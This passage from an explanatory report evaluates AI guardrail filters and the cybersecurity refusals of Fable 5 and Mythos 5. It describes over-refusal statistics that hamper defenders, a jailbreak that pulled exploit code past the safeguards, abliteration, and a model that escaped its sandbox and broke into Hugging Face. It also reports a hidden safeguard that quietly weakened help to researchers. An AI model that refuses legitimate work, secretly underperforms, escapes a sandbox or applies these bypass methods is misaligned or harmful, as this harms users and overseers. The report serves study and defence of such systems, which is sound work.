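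The harmful prompts came from two public collections, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest. XSTest also supplied 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- The model answered alone.
- Jev scored each prompt first, and the program blocked any prompt with a score of 0.5 or more.
- The program blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 without further checks. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer, and Jev then judged the answer.

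The first three rows of the table give the results. The last two show the results after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that each arrangement refused 4 per cent of the harmless prompts.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers that Jev reviewed, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
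| Input filter with selective output review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input filter, adjusted | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Selective output review, adjusted | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

It's hard to tell from the first three rows whether the selective review is an improvement. It refuses fewer harmless prompts than the plain input filter but answers more harmful ones, and the plain filter could have done the same with a higher threshold. At the same rate of over-refusal, the original selective review does worse than the plain filter (5.6 per cent of harmful prompts answered against 4.6), and the adjusted one does slightly better (3.9 per cent).

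Even this small advantage may not be real, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts on which they measured the result. When they chose thresholds on 60 per cent of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both arrangements answered 2.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and refused 14 per cent of the harmless ones. The best setting for the selective review was to review nothing. The refusal rate exceeded the researchers' target of at most 10 per cent, but the test included only 100 harmless prompts, so the four extra refusals could be chance.

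The output review probably helped so little because Jev received the answer without the question. It reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, of which 7 responded to harmful prompts and 6 to harmless ones. One harmless prompt was a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo. The plain input filter blocked the question, while the selective arrangement let the model answer and then blocked the answer.

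The figure of 73.2 per cent for the model alone overstates how often it gave harmful answers, because the program counted any reply that did not look like a refusal as "answered". One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 such replies to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. If that share holds for the rest, about 62 per cent of the harmful prompts led to a harmful answer. The same correction would also lower the figures for the filtered systems, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

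The choice of test prompts matters even more. With the plain input filter, the system answered 0.4 per cent of the harmful prompts from AdvBench but 7.5 per cent of those from XSTest. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold would have caught them. Testing only on AdvBench would make the filter look nearly perfect.

The harmless prompts are also unusual because they come from XSTest and are designed to resemble dangerous ones. A refusal rate of 10.8 per cent on these prompts doesn't mean Jev would block one in ten of the furniture maker's letters. The experiment also used fixed prompts, so it gives no estimate of what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

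### Comparing filters with one another

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 filters on ten collections of text. Five collections contained attacks, and five contained legitimate requests, including some that look harmful. The filters ranged from small classifiers and commercial services to general-purpose models with three different prompts. The results include no system without a filter, so a company can use them to choose between filters but not to estimate how much harm any of them would prevent.

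The table gives some of the F1 scores. PHTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and "role prompts" is a collection of popular instructions that tell a chatbot to play a role. The times come from the tests with attacks.

| Filter | PHTest | Role prompts | WildJailbreak | Advanced jailbreaks | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.07 |
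| Bedrock (Amazon) | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.785 | 0.994 | 0.20 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.895 | 0.988 | 8.59 |

Azure got a perfect score on PHTest, but so would a filter that never blocks anything, and Azure caught very few of the jailbreaks in the last two collections. Bedrock, by contrast, did very well on advanced jailbreaks but very poorly on harmless role prompts.

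F1 also makes over-refusal look smaller than it is. If a collection contains only harmless requests and the filter passes a share r of them, then:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), so r = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.857 means that the filter blocked a quarter of the requests. With an F1 of 0.112, Bedrock would have blocked about 94 per cent of the role prompts. Both figures assume that neither collection contains any harmful items.

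Kumar and colleagues' data show that none of the 22 filters was best at everything. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that there is "no free lunch", meaning that any attempt to let less harm through must make the filter slower, block more legitimate requests or reduce the value of the answers. Some improvements had only small drawbacks. The detailed prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on all five collections of attacks, while its results on legitimate requests were almost as good and the difference in delay was small. Asking a model to reason didn't always help. The reasoning version of Mistral Large took more than six times as long as the simple version and did worse on all five collections of legitimate requests.

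A company faces the trade-off when it has a good filter and can change only the threshold, but a company with a poor filter can often improve everything at once by replacing it. For example, Enkrypt AI's filter was faster than Guardrails AI's and outscored it on all ten collections.

All five researchers work at Enkrypt AI, however. The company's filter scored a perfect 1.000 on a collection of long jailbreaks that the team assembled, where the next best score was 0.840. On WildJailbreak, which other researchers built, several competitors did better. Buyers should therefore give more weight to the collections from outside the company, although these results don't prove that the comparison is unfair.

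*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which Red Hat published in October, also compares filters with other filters. It compares Jev-type decision models with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome because its OpenShift AI platform includes NeMo Guardrails, which it advertises as needing no separate NVIDIA subscription. The comparison can help customers who have already decided to install a filter choose which kind, but like the work at Enkrypt AI, it can't show how much a filter adds to a model's own refusals.

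### Constitutional Classifiers and its successor

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* compares "refusals only" with "both". The filters protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Anthropic's researchers trained them from a written document, the constitution, which lists what the filters should forbid and permit. It might permit a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbid one for mustard gas. Training went as follows:

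1. The researchers wrote the constitution in ordinary language.
2. A language model used it to generate requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software varied these examples, for instance by translating them and by recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers added a large set of harmless conversations, to teach the filters what to leave alone.
5. They trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers as the model writes them.

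If a new danger emerges, the researchers can amend the constitution, generate new examples and train the filters again, without changing Claude itself.

Anthropic tested a prototype guardrail system by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests and was too expensive to run for the company to use it in a product.

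The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 jailbreak prompts that a language model had generated. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

This is a large effect on a model that already had trained refusals, but the 86 per cent figure covers only prompts designed to get past those refusals, not all dangerous requests. Claude would have refused plain requests for weapons instructions much more often, so the filters would have made less difference.

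The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, a difference that could be due to chance given the sample size. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

The 4.4 per cent figure came from a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the improved system for about a week, this time with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got past the filters on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters made attacks much harder, but determined people could still defeat them.

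*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, mostly compares one set of filters with another. Its main changes, described in earlier sections, were to judge the question and answer together, to run a first check that uses little compute before one that uses more, and to use probes on the model's activations.

| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| What the filters judge | Question and answer separately | Question and answer together |
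| Effect on ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% of requests flagged |
| Added computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Result of human testing | One universal jailbreak in the public test | One serious weakness in about 1,700 hours |

The figure for added computation agrees with the changes reported earlier. Starting from 23.7 per cent, a 50 per cent increase from judging whole exchanges and then a cut to about a fortieth give 0.9 per cent (23.7 × 1.5 / 40).

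The two human tests are harder to compare. They involved different people, questions and versions of Claude, so the result in 2026 may be better partly because the system was easier to defend or the testers were less effective. Anthropic also ran both tests on its own product. The gain in security is therefore much less certain than the reduction in the extra computing needed.

These filters cover a narrow set of subjects. Safeguards for other purposes may help much less, as they did in the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer.

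### What filters cost

Over-refusal is the best-measured cost, but the measured rates range from 0.05 per cent of requests to Claude to about a quarter of the requests in PHTest when a reasoning model judges them. Most of the difference comes from the requests. PHTest and XSTest contain items chosen because filters tend to get them wrong, whereas most people who use Claude never mention anything that resembles a weapon. An average over all users can also hide a much higher rate in one profession, as many people in computer security complain.

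A model with no filter can still refuse harmless prompts. To count the refusals a filter adds, a company has to subtract those the model would have made anyway. In the Jev study, the filter caused 24 of the 27 refusals of harmless prompts, and the model caused the other 3.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* also reports delays, which ranged from 0.04 to 8.9 seconds per item across the filters it tested. If the mail assistant ran six checks to answer a supplier, one before and one after each model call, they would add about 0.3 seconds with Enkrypt AI's filter and roughly 50 seconds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using reasoning. Running some checks alongside the model, or checking an answer in pieces while it streams, can hide part of this delay.

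Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the documentation for a service that relays requests to language models, says that guardrails add "some latency" but gives no figure. If a customer has set the service to block a category of harm, it also fails closed, so an outage of the filter stops the whole assistant.

The amount of extra computation depends mainly on the kind of filter. According to LiteLLM's *llm as a judge*, each request or response that a judge model examines requires one extra model call. If the furniture maker had a judge examine both, each question would need three model calls instead of one, which would triple the cost if the judge were as expensive per call as the main model. Anthropic's overhead of about 1 per cent is far lower, but a customer who rents a model usually can't build filters from its internal activations.

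A decision model may be a cheap alternative. PromptQL lists Jev at $0.042 per million tokens, with a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. At that price, checking a million 200-token messages would cost $8.40. But PromptQL sells software that uses Jev, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari didn't measure delay or cost, so these figures still need an independent test.

Critics mostly argue about the loss of privacy, which none of these experiments measured. If the filter runs on another company's computers, that company receives the text. To check that no letter leaks Mrs Bell's address, the furniture maker might have to send every letter, including the address, to the filter's vendor. Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* suggests considering Jev where the customer permits "external processing", because Snowflake's tests used Jev through an online service. It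 names two open-weight alternatives, Decider-2B and Laya, that a company can run itself.

The risk depends on what the vendor stores, who can read it and whether the text would have left the company anyway. The furniture maker already sends its letters to its model provider, so a filter from the same provider adds little exposure. A filter from a new vendor adds another place the letters could leak from. Running the filter on the company's own computers avoids this, but the company has to pay for and maintain the hardware.

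The last drawback is that people often can't tell why a filter blocked something, or even whether a filter or the model refused. An employee whose letter was blocked could fix it in a minute if the program named the rule and showed her the sentence that broke it.

Some products return more information. When LiteLLM's judge blocks a request, it can send the developer's program a score, a reason and a pass or fail for each criterion. The developer can decide how much of this to show the user. Showing all of it would also help attackers, who could use the scores to learn which changes bring them closer to the threshold. The furniture maker could reasonably show full explanations to its own staff and very little to strangers who write to its public mailbox.

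The studies here count only refusals, not the time people lose to unexplained ones, although that time could be measured. They therefore count a refusal that an employee can correct in ten seconds the same as one that makes her give up.

### When a company can do without a filter

A filter is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh these drawbacks. Suppose the furniture maker sets up a second assistant that suggests names for new chairs. Two designers use it, and it has no tools and receives no text from outside the company. The worst likely outcome is a list of bad names that the designers throw away. A filter for offensive language would probably do more harm than good, especially if it blocked "cock bead", a common moulding around the edge of a drawer.

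For an assistant that can do real damage, the calculation depends on how many forbidden requests the model already refuses. Suppose the company receives 200,000 requests a year, of which 20 are forbidden, and the model refuses 18 of those. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the other two would prevent an average of 1.9 harmful answers a year. If the filter also blocks 0.38 per cent of legitimate requests, it would produce about 760 false positives a year, which would cost €3,800 at €5 of staff time each.

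The filter then pays for itself only if a harmful answer costs more than 3,800 / 1.9 = €2,000, excluding the cost of running the filter. With a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the break-even point falls to about €260. If the model had no trained refusals, the filter would prevent 19 harmful answers instead of 1.9, and both break-even points would be a tenth as high. A company can therefore reasonably reject a filter for a well-trained model in a low-risk job but install it around a model that refuses nothing.

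The argument for relying on refusals is weakest in its use of the number 18, which describes past requests. An attacker who finds a wording that the model accepts can use it repeatedly. Even GPT-5.5's perfect record in AgentDojo covered only fixed attacks.

Defenders of filters reply that filters can be changed without retraining the model. A developer can add a phrase to a banned list in a minute or rewrite a guard model's policy in an afternoon. Retraining a classifier takes longer, but usually much less time than training the main model, and it leaves the main model unchanged. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so its own filter may be the only defence it can fix itself.

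The same flexibility helps with over-refusal. Cognetti and Krishnamachari reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8 to 4.0 per cent by changing only the threshold, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 2.4 to 4.6 per cent. A company that dislikes a model's trained refusals would have to switch models or wait for the provider to change them.

This is a strong argument for filters where attacks change quickly and someone is watching for them, but a much weaker one for a small company that installs a filter and never checks it again. That company may get better protection from a provider that regularly improves its model's refusals than from an outdated filter.

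### Liability when a guardrail is missing or bypassed

Qi and colleagues suggest that liability in the United States may differ between a company that had no guardrails and one whose guardrails an attacker bypassed. Under American law, negligence generally depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and a third party's deliberate act can weaken the link between the company's conduct and the damage. A company that had installed reasonable protection could therefore argue that the attacker was responsible, which would be harder for a company with no protection.

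Having a guardrail wouldn't by itself decide the case. If researchers had already published ways around that filter, the injured person could argue that the company should have expected the attack. Courts may also have to decide what counts as a guardrail. Qi and colleagues count trained refusals as guardrails, so a company that relied on those refusals would have guardrails in their sense. A court might still ask whether the furniture maker can take credit for training that its supplier did.

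The argument about attackers doesn't apply to accidents. If the assistant mistakenly tells a customer that a varnish is safe for a baby's cot, nobody has bypassed a guardrail, and the furniture maker would have to justify whatever precautions it took to prevent such mistakes.

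## When guardrails block legitimate security work

False positives are especially hard to avoid in computer security because people who protect software and people who attack it often need the same answer. The furniture maker's IT specialist might give a model the web shop's code and ask it to find flaws that would let a stranger read customers' orders. A thief with a copy of the code could send the same request.

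### One request with two purposes

A filter that reads only the text must treat the owner and the thief the same way when they send the same request. Suppose 1,000 people send this request and 10 of them are thieves. Blocking it turns away 990 honest people, while allowing it helps 10 thieves. Better training can't fix this, because nothing in the text separates the two groups. Even the exact guard that Amer and colleagues define wouldn't help, because it blocks a fixed set of strings, and no set of strings can express "help the owner but not the thief".

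One compromise is to let a model find flaws but not exploit them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusing to help with cybersecurity, explains why this doesn't satisfy security firms. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice, or appear only in a rare configuration. Testers therefore build a controlled attack to learn how urgent the repair is, and run it again afterwards to check that the repair works.

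The compromise also protects less than it seems to. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it.

### What Claude Fable 5 blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects and hand them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

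Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The rules Anthropic later published are narrower and fall into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, sending out stolen data | Block everything |
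| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, so any block is probably an error |

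Some of these distinctions are hard to apply to text. The rules prohibit debugging malware but treat reverse engineering it as benign, and an analyst trying to get a captured virus to run in a laboratory may need to do both. The rule about finding flaws depends on how hard a flaw is to find, which nobody knows until someone has found it, so an output filter is more likely to apply the rule correctly than an input filter.

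Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions would trigger the fallback, a figure that also includes biology and chemistry.

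Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users considered the safeguards too broad, and cited their complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. After a later change to the filters, the security firm Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* also objected that the guardrails "trip over defensive work" and send it to weaker models.

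Another complaint concerned a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic's technical documentation said the model would give less effective help with developing advanced language models and would not tell the user. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known that the company had weakened it on purpose. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, though he would have preferred the company to drop it.

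In a post about Fable 5, Anthropic defends its broad biology filter by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's constitution with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses. The cyber filter became stricter first, because of events in Washington.

### The export controls of June 2026

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, a request the furniture maker's IT specialist might well make too.

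CyberScoop reported that this finding and a similar claim by another researcher alarmed the Trump administration, which reasoned that America's adversaries could do whatever American researchers could. The government then acted quickly:

1. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.
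2. On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
3. On 30 June, it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic tested less capable models on the same code. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same flaws. Every model tested could also produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the test.

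The test shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the same request might produce from different code. If the code contained only easy flaws, the test couldn't show how Fable 5 would respond to a hard one, or whether Anthropic's output filters would have stopped the answer.

A larger gap in the government's reasoning is that bypassing a filter is dangerous only if the model then provides something the adversary lacks. Anthropic argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

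Anthropic considered the disputed behaviour ordinary defensive work, but settled the dispute by training a new classifier to block it. The company says the reported method now fails more than 99 per cent of the time. It also admits that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

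To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have,
- how many kinds of attack it works for,
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a working attack, and
- how easily an attacker could learn the method.

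If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that revealed it just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would presumably score zero too. The government might have scored it differently, and the draft doesn't say who would decide.

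### The safety penalty

In *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when guardrails meant for the general public block their work. An analyst whose model won't explain a piece of malware has to analyze it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still in the network. Bianco argues that attackers don't lose this time because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

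Bianco's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an OpenAI test, a model with its guardrails deliberately removed escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Bianco says the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how much. The case shows that a refusal can come at a very bad time and that a well-prepared defender can get around it, though Bianco is right that few companies are in the business of hosting models.

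To show how often models refuse, he links to research on "refusal bias". *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) studies 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2 per cent of them outright. The refusal rate was 43.8 per cent for strengthening a system's defences, 34.3 per cent for analysing malware and 18.9 per cent for responding to an incident. It was zero for analysing logs, a task that rarely involves the language of attacks.

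Words such as "exploit" and "payload" had the largest effect on refusals. Models refused requests containing them 2.72 times as often as similar requests without them. Models also refused students more often when they said they had permission. When the researchers removed such statements from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Campbell attributes this to models treating a claim of permission as a sign of danger. This may be a sensible reaction to a claim that anyone can type, but it means that honest users can't avoid refusals by explaining who they are.

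This is good evidence that models often refuse defenders, but weaker evidence for the safety penalty as Bianco describes it. The study predates Fable 5, covered only the models' own refusals and not those of separate filters, and didn't measure how much time defenders lost. If an analyst makes 40 requests during an incident and the model refuses 18.9 per cent of them, or about 7.6, she loses 38 minutes if she spends five minutes doing each refused task by hand. She loses less than four if she has a second model ready and can switch in half a minute, so the penalty depends at least as much on her preparations as on the refusal rate.

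Guardrails also create some extra work for attackers. Bianco writes that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own computers after providers banned them from hosted ones. The groups had evidently considered the hosted models worth using, so the ban at least forced them to make the effort of moving. An open-weight model that is good enough for the attacker is also available to the defender.

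Some defenders already run models on their own systems. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, told reporters that his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, and use local systems to search for flaws and build exploits. They do this partly because of refusals, but also because an unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars and Crowdfense doesn't want to send one to another company's servers. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, says the refusals are driving law-abiding specialists to Chinese open models.

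Talos has a commercial interest here because it offers emergency incident response and gains customers when companies doubt they can handle incidents alone. Cisco also sells AI Defense, a product for controlling AI agents. However, ITPro lists Cisco among the companies that received early access to Mythos, so Cisco has less reason than most to complain about refusals. Bianco's advice is sound whatever his employer sells. He tells companies to record how often their model refuses and to have an alternative ready.

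### A refusal as a clue

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike proposed using guardrail refusals to find vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". If a guardrail reacts to a piece of code, the reaction may indicate a problem that defenders can investigate.

The idea is plausible for a filter like Fable 5's, which is supposed to react when the model is about to describe a serious flaw. The clue's usefulness depends on how much more often the filter reacts to flawed code than to sound code. Suppose the furniture maker's software has 1,000 files, 10 of them with a serious flaw, and the IT specialist asks a model to review each one. The filter blocks the review of 6 of the 10 flawed files and of 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. If she examines only these 56 files, about one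 in nine will have a serious flaw, compared with one in 100 across all the files, but she will miss the other four flawed files.

If the filter blocked both kinds of file equally often, she would learn nothing from the blocks. Campbell's findings make this a real possibility, because a file might trigger a guardrail merely by containing the word "exploit" in a comment. A wide safety margin also makes each block less informative, since the filter then blocks more sound code.

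Anyone else who has the code can use the same clue. A thief could submit the 1,000 files and learn which 56 to study, even if the model never described a flaw. The list would be most useful to the thief if the filter reacted only to serious flaws, which is how defenders would like it to work. The provider could hide the reason for a block, but honest users would then understand their refusals even less.

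CrowdStrike has several products that benefit from this idea. Its *Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service* advertises scanning for flaws with the company's "premier access to frontier cyber models" and having experts interpret the results. *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models* (Villamil, 2026) describes security models that CrowdStrike developed with Nvidia. A customer should therefore ask for the two rates in the example, measured on code with known flaws.

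### Text that sets off a filter on purpose

Campbell calls refusals a "denial of service". Nobody in his study caused them deliberately, but an attacker could. A filter on incoming mail scans text written by outsiders, and if that text triggers it, the assistant stops working. Suppose the furniture maker's program passes the morning's mail to the model in one batch and abandons the batch if any message triggers the filter. One hostile message would then leave every customer in the batch without an answer. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems and doesn't have to get anything past the filter.

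Refusals are a greater risk for investigators of a break-in, because the intruder wrote some of the files they need to examine. If those files make the model refuse, the intruder has slowed the investigation. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the paper behind Campbell's article, warns that autonomous defensive agents can't rephrase the question or open another program as a person can.

Lowering the filter's threshold makes the problem worse. Switching the filter off after repeated hits would be a mistake, because an attacker could then disable it by triggering it repeatedly. A safer design sets aside only the message that caused the block, processes the rest and shows the blocked message to an employee. Providers should also be careful about suspending a customer's account over text the customer only received.

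### Different safeguards for different users

Since the text of a request doesn't reveal who is asking, a provider can try to find out in another way. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in who does it and with what authorisation. A provider that knows its users can apply fewer filters to some of their requests.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow this plan, and their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appear to follow it too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the users of Mythos 5 at launch as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The US government and approved biology researchers also qualified, but the furniture maker does not.

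For professionals outside that group, InternetUA describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Verified specialists get a model that refuses less, though plainly harmful actions remain banned. OpenAI lets them look for flaws, analyse malware and test fixes, but requires further approval for riskier work such as building exploits under controlled conditions. Specialists still complain that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

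OpenAI also runs a program called Daybreak. OpenAI said in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards. The program offers models under two names, Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue, presumably after the security trade's "red teams", which attack, and "blue teams", which defend. OpenAI says that Intuit, which makes financial software, used both to build NightFalcon, a tool that looks for flaws in business processes that run across several programs. For example, one employee might be able to change another's approved expense claim from $50 to $500 without triggering a new approval. Intuit reports that 87 per cent of the tool's findings were real flaws, which it fixed, and that the rest were harmless. This figure doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed.

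OpenAI's account of NightFalcon doesn't explain who may join Daybreak or how the company checks identity, and Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 don't describe its checks either. A full check would have to establish that the applicant is who she claims to be, that she does security work, and that she has permission to test the target system. The first two can be settled once, when she opens an account, but permission changes with every job. A verified penetration tester could still use the model to attack a former employer. Campbell suggests that the surrounding system should signal permission to the model, so that a user can't claim it just by typing it in the prompt.

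A third company can take over part of this task. Help Net Security's *Chainguard Harness uses frontier AI to test running applications for vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a Chainguard service that uses Mythos 5.1 for customers who have no access to it themselves. The customer connects its code repository. The service then builds a copy of the program, has the model attack that copy in a virtual machine without network access, and delivers a fix that staff have reviewed. The network restriction matters more than the customer's identity because it keeps the model from reaching anybody else's system. A dishonest customer could still submit someone else's code and learn its flaws, so Chainguard has to prevent that.

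Preventing misuse thus depends on whoever grants access instead of on the filter. If a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests, removing it for verified users keeps the share of requests that do harm the same only if those users are 100 times less likely than the public to send a harmful one. Careful vetting might achieve this, but the calculation has to include stolen accounts and dishonest employees. Verified accounts are valuable to thieves because they give access to the model without the filter.

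Those who control access to models also gain power over who can use them to defend themselves. The export controls made access depend on nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify it. An honest small foreign firm may still fail to qualify. Guardrails also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and Forrester warns customers that safety monitoring and possible government access are now closely linked.

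### Models without the developer's filters

None of these checks applies to a model that people run themselves. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and use a technique called "abliteration" to remove its trained refusals. Bianco says attackers seldom need abliteration because some models refuse so little.

Critics conclude that filters on hosted models are pointless because they stop honest defenders while attackers download other models. IBM engineer Jeff Crume makes a milder version of this argument in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*. He argues that responsible developers will install guardrails but others won't, and that one attacker is enough. He considers this a losing battle but still worth fighting.

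The conclusion would follow if open models could do everything hosted ones can. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. IBM's article says GLM-5.2 matches Mythos in benchmarks but doesn't name the benchmarks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague replicated Anthropic's few verifiable cyber results with a much smaller and cheaper model. The company did this by improving the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Replicating known results is easier than producing new ones, so a gap may remain, but neither side has measured it in a way the other accepts.

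Anthropic's defence in June supports the critics on one point. If Kimi K2.7 can find the flaws in Amazon's report, blocking Fable 5 from finding them does little to stop an attacker. Under Anthropic's own categories, a flaw is high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so the filter should block less as open models improve, but the classifier Anthropic added in June blocks more.

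Another reply to the critics is that capable models are expensive to run. Bianco himself writes that most security teams can't realistically build and run the most capable kind in-house. The same must be true of many criminals, though not of states. But a criminal may be able to rent the hardware or settle for a smaller model. High costs reduce the number of attackers more than they reduce the damage that the best-funded ones can do.

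Many people who misuse a model aren't professionals. Someone who wants to put spyware on a former partner's phone will probably ask whatever assistant he already uses, and may give up if it refuses. A filter on a popular hosted model can prevent this kind of harm even if GLM-5.2 would have helped him, although none of these sources measures how many people give up.

The critics' argument also applies only to filters that keep dangerous help from the user. The furniture maker's check for customers' addresses protects its customers from mistakes and planted instructions, and it is just as useful when anyone can download an unfiltered model. If anything, open weights give the company more filtering to do itself. Its IT specialist could download GLM-5.2 to study a suspicious attachment that Fable 5 won't discuss. If she later connected that model to the mailbox, the company would have to install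 its own filter to protect the invoices from instructions planted in a supplier's message.
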